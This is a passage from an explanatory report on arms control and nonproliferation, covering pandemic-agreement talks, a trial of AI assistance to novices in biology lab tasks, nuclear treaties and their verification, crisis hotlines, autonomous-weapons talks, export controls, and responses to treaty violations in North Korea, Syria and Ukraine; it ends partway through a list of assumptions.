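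The main dispute is over how firmly to tie access to samples and data to the sharing of benefits. UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post* reports that the African Group wants countries or regions to keep control of their samples and data. A manufacturer would need an access agreement with them and a benefit-sharing agreement with the WHO. This would protect countries that supplied samples in the past and then waited for vaccines, but negotiating two agreements could delay the response to an emergency. Nine rounds of talks since July 2025 have produced no agreement, according to news.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*. Three more will take place between January and March 2027, and the deadline is the World Health Assembly that May.

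### How much AI helps people without training

Specialist scientists have used AI models to design new viruses. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) points out that these viruses infect bacteria, not humans. A separate worry is that a chatbot could give someone with no training the practical help that used to require an experienced colleague.

The best direct evidence comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks chosen to resemble the work of producing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the core sequence of tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the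 76 without it (6.6 percent).

That result doesn't suggest a large benefit, but so few people succeeded in either group that the comparison can't rule one out. Even if AI had doubled the success rate, from 6.6 to about 13 percent, a trial of this size would have missed the effect more than half the time. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

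AI companies had been more cautious about models of the same generation. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make such weapons, and OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent in July. The trial doesn't prove these decisions wrong. A company that waits for proof of danger will release the model before it has that proof, and the burden of safeguards is small compared with the harm a pandemic would do.

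The companies' later judgements concern stronger models and more capable users. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it fell short of the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense also thinks language models can now give meaningful technical guidance throughout the process of engineering a pathogen. Neither statement is as strong evidence as a randomised trial, and Anthropic was assessing its own product.

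The trial doesn't show how large the risk is now, because its participants used models from mid-2025 and developers have since released much more capable ones. It also tested only novices, so it didn't measure how much a trained biologist would gain. Better models might not help novices proportionally more, since much of the difficulty lies in handling equipment and noticing mistakes, which written advice may not fix. Finding out would require repeating the trial with current models and enough participants to detect a moderate effect, and nobody appears to have published such a trial.

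## War between major powers: arms limits and crisis communication

No treaty covers war between major powers the way the CWC covers nerve gas. The UN Charter forbids countries from attacking each other, but the major powers can veto enforcement by the Security Council. Governments have instead managed the risk with two sets of agreements. One limits long-range weapons, so that neither side fears falling far behind. The other consists of hotlines, rules for ships at sea and advance notices, which help prevent an accident or a misreading from starting a war.

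### What satellites could count

The Soviet Union refused to admit foreign inspectors, so the first limits had to apply to things each side could count from outside. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced an agreement in May 1972 that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, meaning silos on land and tubes on submarines. The United States had 1,054 launchers on land and the Soviet Union about 1,600. A silo is a large concrete structure and takes many months to build, so satellites were very unlikely to miss a new one.

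Each side relied on national technical means, which included satellites, radars that track missile tests, and seismographs that register underground nuclear explosions. In the 1972 agreement, each side promised not to interfere with the other's tools, for instance by blinding a satellite, and not to deliberately conceal things from them. The second promise soon caused a dispute. American crews had put up shelters to keep the weather off silos while they worked on them, and Soviet officials complained that the shelters hid the work from their satellites. The United States eventually made the shelters smaller.

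The agreement didn't limit warheads, which satellites couldn't count. By 1975 the United States had put new missiles with three warheads each into 550 of its silos, raising the number of warheads in them from 550 to 1,650 without adding launchers. The Soviet Union followed with a missile that could carry ten warheads.

Putting several warheads on each missile made crises more dangerous as well as arsenals bigger. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in silos, with ten warheads on each missile. Whichever fires first can use 20 missiles to aim two warheads at every enemy silo, and still have 80 missiles left. If each missile carried one warhead, the same attack would take 200 missiles, twice as many as the attacker has. Missiles on submarines reduce the temptation to strike first, because an attacker can't find them all, but they don't remove it.

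A second SALT treaty, signed in 1979, tried to limit missiles with several warheads by using a counting rule. Once a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted toward the limit, even if it carried only one. Each side could watch the other's tests, so the rule needed no inspectors. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, so the US Senate never approved the treaty, but both governments largely kept to its limits until 1986.

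### Inspectors at missile bases

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. A complete ban is easier to check than a limit in one respect, since finding a single missile proves a violation. But many of these missiles were carried on trucks that could be hidden in a shed, so satellites were not enough to verify the ban. Inspections were also needed, and Mikhail Gorbachev accepted them after earlier Soviet leaders had refused.

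Inspectors checked the declared missiles, watched the two countries destroy 2,692 of them by 1991, and could visit former bases at short notice. They also monitored the gates of one factory in each country for 13 years. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, still made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so American inspectors had to check the containers leaving it.

Those inspection rights ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and inspectors had no right to check. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

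New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, used satellites, data and inspectors to check compliance. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers whether deployed or not. Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026).

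New START counted the warheads on each missile but counted each bomber as one warhead, even though an American B-52 could carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles. The usual justification is that bombers are too slow to be good weapons for a surprise attack, and that neither country normally kept nuclear weapons loaded on them. The rule meant that a country could legally have well over 1,550 warheads ready for use.

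Twice a year the two governments exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and bombers, giving the location of each. Every missile and bomber had an identifying number. Between these exchanges they notified each other of changes, such as a missile leaving a factory or arriving at a base. Each government could carry out up to ten inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons and up to eight at places that held only non-deployed ones.

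At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the hosts opened its front end and let them count the warheads. Covers hid the warheads' design, much as shrouds hide a company's equipment during a chemical inspection.

Checking just one missile per visit can make cheating a large risk for a small gain. Suppose a country has 400 missiles and secretly puts an extra warhead on each of 40, adding less than 3 percent to its permitted total. If inspectors spent all ten yearly visits on missiles, they would have about a two in three chance of choosing at least one of the 40 within a year, and about a 96 percent chance within three. The country could cheat more safely by hiding whole missiles at unlisted sites, which the other side still relied on satellites and spies to find.

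The treaty also left out short-range weapons and warheads in storage. Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* puts the American and Russian stockpiles at more than 5,000 warheads each, so the main limit applied to less than a third of them.

### Three governments and no agreed number

Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia's last declaration, from September 2022, listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. Since the treaty expired in February 2026, either country has been free to load stored warheads onto its existing missiles, which would require no new silos for satellites to detect.

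Russia says it wants arms control talks with the United States, but the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said in late September that they would take a long time (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). A source had told Kommersant in August that Moscow saw no point in making further offers under the current conditions. In October Peskov said that Russia could not ignore the British and French arsenals (VietNamNet, *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*). The French arsenal has become harder to count, because President Macron announced in March that France would enlarge it and stop publishing its size.

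President Trump wants a "new, improved and modernized" agreement that includes China. China has more than 600 warheads, and the Pentagon expects it to have 1,000 by the end of the decade (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*). Finding a limit that suits the United States, Russia and China is hard. A common ceiling of 1,550 would let China more than double its arsenal. A ceiling of 600 on all warheads would require the United States and Russia to give up nearly nine-tenths of theirs. Unequal limits are possible, but either China would have to accept a permanently smaller arsenal or the other two would have to let it catch up.

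At Shenzhen in November, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Croucher thinks the declaration "probably belongs in the trash" (*Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, 2026). That may be too harsh on the dialogue, which could deal with hotlines and launch notices before anyone agrees on weapons numbers.

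### Hotlines, rules at sea and advance notice

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to send, decode and translate. The Soviet ambassador in Washington sent his coded telegrams through a telegraph company, whose messenger collected them by bicycle. Nikita Khrushchev had his last message of the crisis read out on the radio to save time. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct line. It used teleprinters instead of telephones because a written message gives translators time and leaves less room for a hasty remark.

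The hotline proved useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, the United States sent aircraft towards it from a carrier in the Mediterranean. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why. Soviet commanders with ships nearby might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the war.

Both navies also worried about accidents at sea. In the 1960s their ships regularly cut across each other's paths, and their aircraft flew low over the other side's ships. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, to use agreed signals, and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at its ships. The navies also agreed to meet every year to go over complaints, so officers could settle them among themselves without their governments having to take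 a public position.

Some agreements call for advance notice of activities that could look like the start of an attack. European countries, the United States and Canada have exchanged notices of large military exercises since 1975. Under the current rules, set out in the Vienna Document of 2011, a country should give 42 days' notice of an exercise with 9,000 or more troops. A 1988 agreement requires Washington and Moscow to tell each other about each test of a long-range ballistic missile at least 24 hours ahead, including the planned date, launch area and expected landing area. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep sending these notices.

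A false alarm on 25 January 1995 shows why such notices matter. Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. The crew of a Russian early-warning radar thought it looked like a missile from an American submarine. A single missile could have been the start of a larger attack, meant to blind Russian radars by exploding high in the atmosphere. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose aides opened the briefcase he would have used to authorise a nuclear strike. Within minutes the radar showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

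Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks before, but nobody had passed the notice on to the radar crew. Specialists disagree about how close Yeltsin came to giving an order, and some think he was never close. A telephone call could hardly have helped in the time available, so a launch notice is useful only if it reaches radar crews before they see the rocket.

### When nobody answers

It's hard to prove that any of these tools prevented a war, because nobody can rerun a crisis without them. The evidence is best for the agreement on incidents at sea. In 1985 the American navy secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents had become much rarer than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Better relations in the 1970s may explain part of the fall, but the improvement lasted into the early 1980s, when relations were very bad. But the agreement didn't settle disputes over where ships were allowed to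 go. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that had entered waters in the Black Sea that the Soviet Union claimed.

A hotline also depends on the other side answering. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China refused. American officials see these calls as a safety measure that should continue whatever the state of relations. Some Chinese analysts think a reliable hotline mainly helps the side that sends ships and aircraft close to the other's coast, by making such patrols less risky. On that view, refusing calls is a deliberate way to make the Americans more careful. It might work, but it also makes an accidental collision harder to keep from escalating.

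Advance notice can fail in the same way. In February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna Document to demand that Russia explain its troop buildup near the Ukrainian border. Russia gave no explanation within the 48 hours allowed and invaded less than two weeks later. No notification rule could have stopped the invasion, because it did not result from a misunderstanding.

Despite these failures, the tools are worth having because they help when both governments want to avoid a war and one is about to misread the other, as in 1967 and 1995. They are also cheap, and setting up a line during a crisis would be far harder than keeping one open. But they are a poor substitute for limits on weapons, because they don't change what each side could gain by firing first.

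### Human control over nuclear use

In 1995 people had to decide what the radar was showing. Militaries now want software that sorts sensor data faster than people can, which raises the question of how much of a nuclear decision a machine should make.

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed at a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022. Russia joined neither statement. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership. By most accounts, the system still could not do this without a few officers in a bunker. Russian commanders have said it remains in service.

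The Lima statement was easy to make because neither government had shown any wish to let a computer make the launch decision. There is also no way to verify it. Satellites can count silos, but they can't show whether an officer or a program approves a launch, and no government would let foreign inspectors examine its command system.

The statement also covers only the final decision. A computer could still classify a radar track as a missile, estimate where it will land and recommend a response. A president with ten minutes to decide would have little basis for overruling the computer, which might in effect make the decision. The statement would do more to prevent a repeat of 1995 if it also covered warning systems. For example, countries could promise that a person would check any software assessment against a second kind of sensor before a leader was asked to act on it. This promise would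 be as hard to verify as the existing statement, but each country would have its own reasons to keep it.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have held talks in Geneva for more than a decade on conventional weapons that choose their own targets. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text, status date* (2025), a draft from the convention's expert group, provisionally describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. A drone that a distant pilot aims and fires would fall outside this description. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the person who switches on an autonomous weapon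 may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

Experts say there is no evidence yet that fully autonomous lethal weapons are in use, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, while activists say drones have independently struck targets in some conflicts. Outsiders usually can't tell how much a human contributed to a particular attack.

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. The convention's Seventh Review Conference then met from 16 November to decide what to do with it. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries proposed opening negotiations on rules, while the United States wanted five years of work on voluntary guidelines. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day.

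Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the draft text changed on the last night. Løvold works for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and his account of who was to blame reflects that, but the changes in wording he reports are specific. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the draft called for states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

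The final decision gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. It does not authorize the group to negotiate a binding treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). But any of the convention's 128 parties can block a decision, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) explains, so Russia or the United States could block one in 2028 as well.

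Most governments say they want binding rules. In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee's resolution that called for negotiations. Reports disagree about where France and Germany stand. IBTimes UK lists them among the countries seeking a strict timetable for binding rules, while Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* ("Killer robots are already here"), a Romanian report that relays The Guardian, lists them with Britain, Japan and others that preferred a voluntary agreement. The Romanian report also counts China among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one.

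### The arguments for and against a treaty

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects, and to restrict the rest. In KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026), ICRC legal adviser Georgia Hinds says that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is wrong in itself and that better technology can't fix this. She also argues that a commander must answer for an unlawful attack, since nobody can hold a machine accountable. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, adds that some of these weapons are easy to buy or build, so criminals and armed groups will get them too.

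The United States replies that the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, a point the ICRC accepts. According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, the United States also says in its conference paper that governments can adopt and update voluntary rules faster as the technology changes. It argues there that nobody has shown these weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians. A weapon might, for example, recognise a hospital and break off its attack.

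The argument about civilians deserves more attention than campaigners usually give it. But it applies only to particular weapons in particular conditions, and a treaty could allow the weapons that pass a test. It also doesn't answer Hinds's moral objection, which would apply even to a machine that made fewer mistakes than a soldier. The argument about speed is weaker, because a government that values voluntary rules for being quick to write shouldn't need five years to write them.

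Both sides have said less about verification. A drone that waits for a pilot's approval may differ from one that doesn't by a few lines of software, which the owner could change after an inspection. Supporters can reply that the laws of war have no routine inspections either, yet still influence what armies buy and how they train. That is a reasonable defence of rules on civilian protection, but it would reassure a rival much less about weapons that give a large advantage in battle.

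Autonomous weapons could also undermine the agreements that prevent accidents. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement was written for captains who can read a signal and decide to hold fire. If two unmanned vessels fired on each other, the two governments might not know why at first, and each would have to persuade the other that it hadn't given the order. Governments could extend the existing rules to unmanned ships and aircraft without settling the argument over a treaty on autonomous weapons.

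Løvold wants supporters to leave the CCW and write a treaty elsewhere, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They could then choose what to ban without a Russian or American veto. But the United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty. Between December 2025 and February 2026, five European countries that border Russia left the landmine ban because they feared an attack.

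## Export controls and the response to violations

The weapons treaties forbid their parties from helping others build the banned weapons, but each government decides which sales this prohibits. Exporting countries have formed four groups to coordinate those decisions. The groups are informal and have no inspectors. Their members agree on lists of sensitive goods and promise to require companies to get a licence to export them.

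| Group | Founded | Members in 2025 | Goods on its lists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | 48 governments | Nuclear material and equipment; dual-use goods such as certain pumps and lasers |
| Australia Group | 1985 | 42 countries and the European Union | Ingredients, microbes and equipment for chemical and biological weapons |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | 35 countries | Missiles, drones and their parts, with the strictest rules for those that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km |
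| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | 42 countries | Conventional arms; dual-use goods such as advanced electronics |

Export control lists have mostly grown after somebody got around them. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device, using plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor that ran with American heavy water. In response, seven nuclear suppliers began meeting the next year. Their first list covered only goods made specially for nuclear work. Iraq later bought ordinary industrial equipment for its secret nuclear programme, so in 1992 the group added a list of dual-use goods. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, uses newly released archives to argue that the group was incomplete until then.

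All four groups decide by consensus, so one member can block a change. Russia belongs to every group except the Australia Group, and since 2022 it has held up many additions to the Wassenaar lists. The United States, Britain, Japan and others responded by adopting similar national controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking tools. American controls on AI chips are also national rules. National controls work as long as the few countries that make a product agree.

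### One licence application

Suppose an American company wants to sell thick lead-glass windows to a foreign laboratory that says it makes medical isotopes. The windows let staff watch radioactive material safely, and a weapons laboratory could use them for the same purpose. If they are at least 10 cm thick, denser than 3 grams per cubic centimetre and larger than 0.09 square metres on the side facing the staff, they are on the dual-use list and the company has to apply to the US Commerce Department for an export licence.

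Officials there consult other departments. They ask whether the windows suit the stated use, so a laboratory with room for four windows would have to explain an order for forty. They also ask whether the buyer has ever been involved in secret purchasing and whether the buyer's country could stop the windows from being resold.

They also check whether another member has refused the same sale. Reitmann (2025), in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, explains that members share their refusals through a secure online portal, and that a government considering a sale another member has refused should consult that member first. Otherwise a buyer could try one country after another until one agreed. The group itself doesn't vote on licences, so the United States makes the final decision.

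If the windows were only 9 cm thick, they would not be on the list. The government could still stop the sale under a catch-all rule, which covers unlisted goods when there is reason to believe they are meant for a weapons programme. Like the general purpose criterion, this rule does not require anyone to foresee every product a weapons programme could use, but it depends on the government knowing something about the buyer.

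Stricter conditions apply to exports of nuclear material and specialised equipment. The buyer's government must promise not to use them for explosives, and a country without nuclear weapons must have IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. The conditions for enrichment technology also include an additional protocol.

Reitmann also reports that members now share less information as relations between them worsen. The IAEA has long wanted to see the refusals, which could show inspectors what a country is trying to buy. Some members object that the data contain commercial secrets, and the group has not reached a consensus. Commercial secrecy seems a poor reason to withhold some of the best available clues to undeclared work, especially as the IAEA already protects the secrets of nuclear plants.

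### The Khan network and Resolution 1540

The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan showed how a buyer could get around suppliers' export controls. In the 1970s he worked for a Dutch company involved in uranium enrichment and took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan. Pakistan built its enrichment programme with parts bought largely from European companies. From the 1980s, Khan and his associates sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

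The network split orders among companies in several countries, lied about who the customer was and shipped goods through trading firms in Dubai. A factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts for Libya. Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In October 2003, Western governments diverted a ship bound for Libya and found some of the parts on board. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and the president pardoned him the next day.

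Export controls did not stop Khan, but they probably slowed his customers, who had to assemble their plants from scattered purchases. Libya spent years and a great deal of money without getting a working enrichment plant. Intelligence agencies, rather than licensing officers, broke up Khan's network.

In April 2004 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which binds every UN member. Governments must not help non-state actors (people or groups acting without a state's authority) get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means of delivering them. They must make it illegal for these actors to seek such weapons, and they must secure sensitive materials and control their export. Countries that had not joined a suppliers' group now had to control exports too.

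The resolution has no inspectors, but a committee of the Council collects national reports and matches countries that need help with others that offer it. Many governments save effort by copying the suppliers' lists. By 2015, 79 of the UN's 193 members had adopted nuclear control lists, according to Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann (2025), in *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses*. Malaysia passed a general law on strategic exports in 2010, six years after the resolution.

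### The complaint that suppliers are a club

Many developing countries regard the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a cartel. The NPT entitles its parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology, and these countries argue that a self-selected group of sellers has no right to add conditions. They want all countries to negotiate the rules. China, although a member of the group, promoted this position through UN General Assembly resolutions in 2021, 2022 and 2024, each adopted with more support than the last.

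The members answer that they refuse very few sales, and that almost all the refusals concern countries with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. They add that sellers trade more readily when they trust the buyer's controls. Maletta and colleagues also cite studies that mostly attribute the success or failure of civilian nuclear power programmes to domestic politics and money.

Some figures support the members' claim about refusals. In 2022, EU countries refused 813 licences for dual-use goods of all kinds, worth 0.04 percent of EU exports. Controls applied to about 2 percent of exports, so officials refused roughly a fiftieth of the controlled trade by value. But these figures leave out sales that companies abandoned before applying, and they don't show how often any one developing country was refused. The Nuclear Suppliers Group publishes no figures of its own, so outsiders can't check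 the claim.

The members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group have a weaker answer to the charge of double standards. In 2008, at American urging, the group exempted India from the requirement for full safeguards, although India had never joined the NPT and the group had been formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. In return, India accepted inspections of its civilian plants and promised to continue its pause in testing. Pakistan received no exemption. The deal brought more Indian plants under inspection, but it also gave India access to nuclear trade that the group denies to other countries because they are outside the treaty.

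### From a finding to a penalty

Export controls sometimes fail, and a government may then break a treaty. The response usually starts with a technical finding, such as a laboratory's report of sarin in a soil sample. If somebody has used a weapon, investigators also need evidence of who used it, which is called attribution. Nuclear inspectors rarely have to work out who is responsible, because the missing or undeclared material is in a known country. Governments then make a political finding by voting that a state has broken its obligations. They may refer the case to the Security Council, which can order sanctions or authorise force.

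North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but didn't let inspectors in until 1992, when it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Unusually good technical work by the IAEA cast doubt on this declaration. Some of the plutonium in a sample slowly decays into americium, so the amount of americium shows how long ago the plutonium was purified. The IAEA's samples pointed to several operations over about three years. North Korea had evidently separated more plutonium than it declared, but inspectors couldn't tell how much.

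In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two sites that appeared to hold waste from the undeclared work. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. The agency's board found it in non-compliance on 1 April and referred the case to the Security Council, which passed a resolution that only called on North Korea to cooperate. China, which could have vetoed sanctions, abstained from the vote.

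The United States instead negotiated a 1994 agreement under which North Korea stayed in the NPT and froze its plutonium plants in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The freeze held for eight years, a better result than the Council had achieved. It collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Council did not impose broad sanctions until then, about 14 years after the laboratory results. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions.

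### Syria

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin killed at least 1,144 people in Ghouta, near Damascus, according to a Syrian rights group (Arab News, *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*). The United States threatened to attack Syria, then agreed with Russia on a plan to dismantle its chemical arsenal. Syria joined the CWC within weeks. Ships took its declared chemicals out of the country in 2014, while the war continued, and the OPCW later verified that they had all been destroyed, along with 27 production facilities.

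Syria had not declared its entire chemical weapons program, and chemical attacks continued. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint UN-OPCW team to identify those responsible. In October 2017 the team blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack that April on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Syria denied responsibility. Russia rejected the finding and vetoed an extension of the team's mandate, and the team shut down in November.

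The OPCW's members then got around the veto by voting 82 to 24, in June 2018, to have the organisation itself identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. Its new team reported in April 2020 that there were reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin twice and chlorine once at Al-Lataminah in March 2017. The OPCW's council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved and everything else it had hidden, but Syria did none of this.

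In April 2021 OPCW members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office, the first time they had punished a member this way. L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* calls the suspension largely symbolic, and President Bashar al-Assad's government went on obstructing the OPCW until rebels overthrew it in December 2024.

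The new government let inspectors in. By May 2026 they had information on more than 100 possible chemical weapons sites besides the 26 that Assad's government had declared, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). They had visited just over 20 places and found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. The Syrian army was also investigating how 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo.

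Syria amended its declaration in June, and on 9 July the OPCW's council restored its rights by consensus. Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* notes that Syria had not met the conditions set in 2021, since 19 of the inspectors' 26 questions were still unresolved. The members had created an exception the previous November that let the council consider progress. That was reasonable because the government that had lied was gone and its successor needed a reason to keep cooperating.

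In August, inspectors verified the destruction of the 42 munitions, which were aerial bombs. The Syrian state news agency's *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026) reports that Syria announced the destruction of a first chemical missile on 26 November. Syria's UN ambassador has complained that Israeli air strikes endanger the teams and have at times stopped their work. Russia still disputes the findings against Assad's government. The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026) reports that Russia's ambassador told the Security Council in September that he had "reasonable doubts" about them.

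### Tear gas in Ukraine

Ukraine says it has documented more than 14,000 cases of Russian forces using munitions with tear gas or other toxic chemicals since 2022. Outside laboratories have tested samples from only a few incidents. Drones drop gas grenades into trenches, which can drive soldiers into the open, where other weapons can hit them.

Ukraine invited OPCW experts to help with one of these, near the village of Illinka on 20 September 2024. The OPCW (2024) reported that two laboratories, working separately, found the tear gas CS in a grenade and in soil from the trench. Experts confirmed CS again after two further visits in 2025. They did not say who had used it. The OPCW's staff said their task was to determine whether the grenades had been found on the front line and "never to look at where the grenades came from", according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons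 Use in Ukraine*.

In November 2026 Ukraine sent all the treaty's parties the results of its own investigation of the Illinka attack. UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results* reports that the investigation traces the grenades from a Russian state factory to a military arsenal and on to units at the front. On 25 November, 34 countries and the EU called on Russia to stop and asked the OPCW to identify those responsible.

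Russia denies the charge. Its representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, told the OPCW conference that the campaign against his country was "absolutely groundless", according to TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*. He accused Ukraine of using tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent, and said Russia had asked the OPCW for help in July 2025. In May 2024 the OPCW had called both sides' accusations insufficiently substantiated.

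The evidence against Russia has become much stronger since then, but the most important part comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia. An independent investigation could test both Ukraine's account of the supply chain and Russia's accusations. The OPCW's 2018 decision already allows its director-general to give a state investigating an attack on its own territory expert help in identifying who was responsible, so members could start there without the Security Council.

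### When punishment fails

When inspectors find a violation, punishment is the step that fails most often. Investigators caught North Korea's false declaration within months and identified Syria's air force as responsible for chemical attacks, and the IAEA's board has referred Iran to the UN Security Council. None of these findings promptly led to a penalty that changed the government's behaviour. Detection failed for years in Iraq and the Soviet Union, and it may fail even more often than punishment, since nobody can count the violations that go unnoticed.

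Violations are hard to punish partly because of how governments have divided the power to punish them. No member of the OPCW has a veto, but the strongest penalty the organisation can impose on its own is to restrict a member's rights. The Security Council can impose much harsher penalties, but any permanent member can veto them.

Some governments have used force instead. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, shortly before it was due to start. The reactor was under IAEA safeguards, but Israel argued that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

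The strike removed one possible source of plutonium, and France never rebuilt the reactor. Defenders of the strike point out that Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began ten years later. Iraqi recordings studied by the historians Hal Brands and David Palkki suggest that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons before 1981, as Israel had feared.

But Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium, and French technicians and inspectors would have monitored it. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who used Iraqi sources and interviewed scientists from the programme, concluded that Iraq's weapons effort had lacked direction before the attack. Afterwards, Saddam committed far more people and money to it, and the scientists turned to enriching uranium in secret.

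The strike therefore probably delayed the plutonium route but sped up the overall bomb programme. Nobody can know what Iraq would have done with a working reactor, but the evidence that the attack spurred the programme is stronger than the evidence that it slowed it. Syria, by contrast, does not seem to have rebuilt a suspected reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. American missiles hit a Syrian airbase in April 2017 in response to the attack on Khan Shaykhun, but the Syrian air force attacked Douma with chlorine a year later, according to the OPCW's investigators.

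A military strike works best against a single large building that the owner can't easily replace. It works much worse against knowledge, small workshops or movable material. It may also end the inspections that showed where the workshops and material were, as it did in Iran. In Iraq, it was inspectors who found the enrichment programme after the 1991 war and supervised the destruction of its equipment.

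## What these regimes assume about the things they control

A regime's success depends partly on the thing it controls, however good its negotiators are.

The nuclear, chemical and biological regimes rely, to different degrees, on seven assumptions that the treaties rarely spell out:

- Inspectors can count the thing. Without a unit, a treaty can't set a numerical limit.
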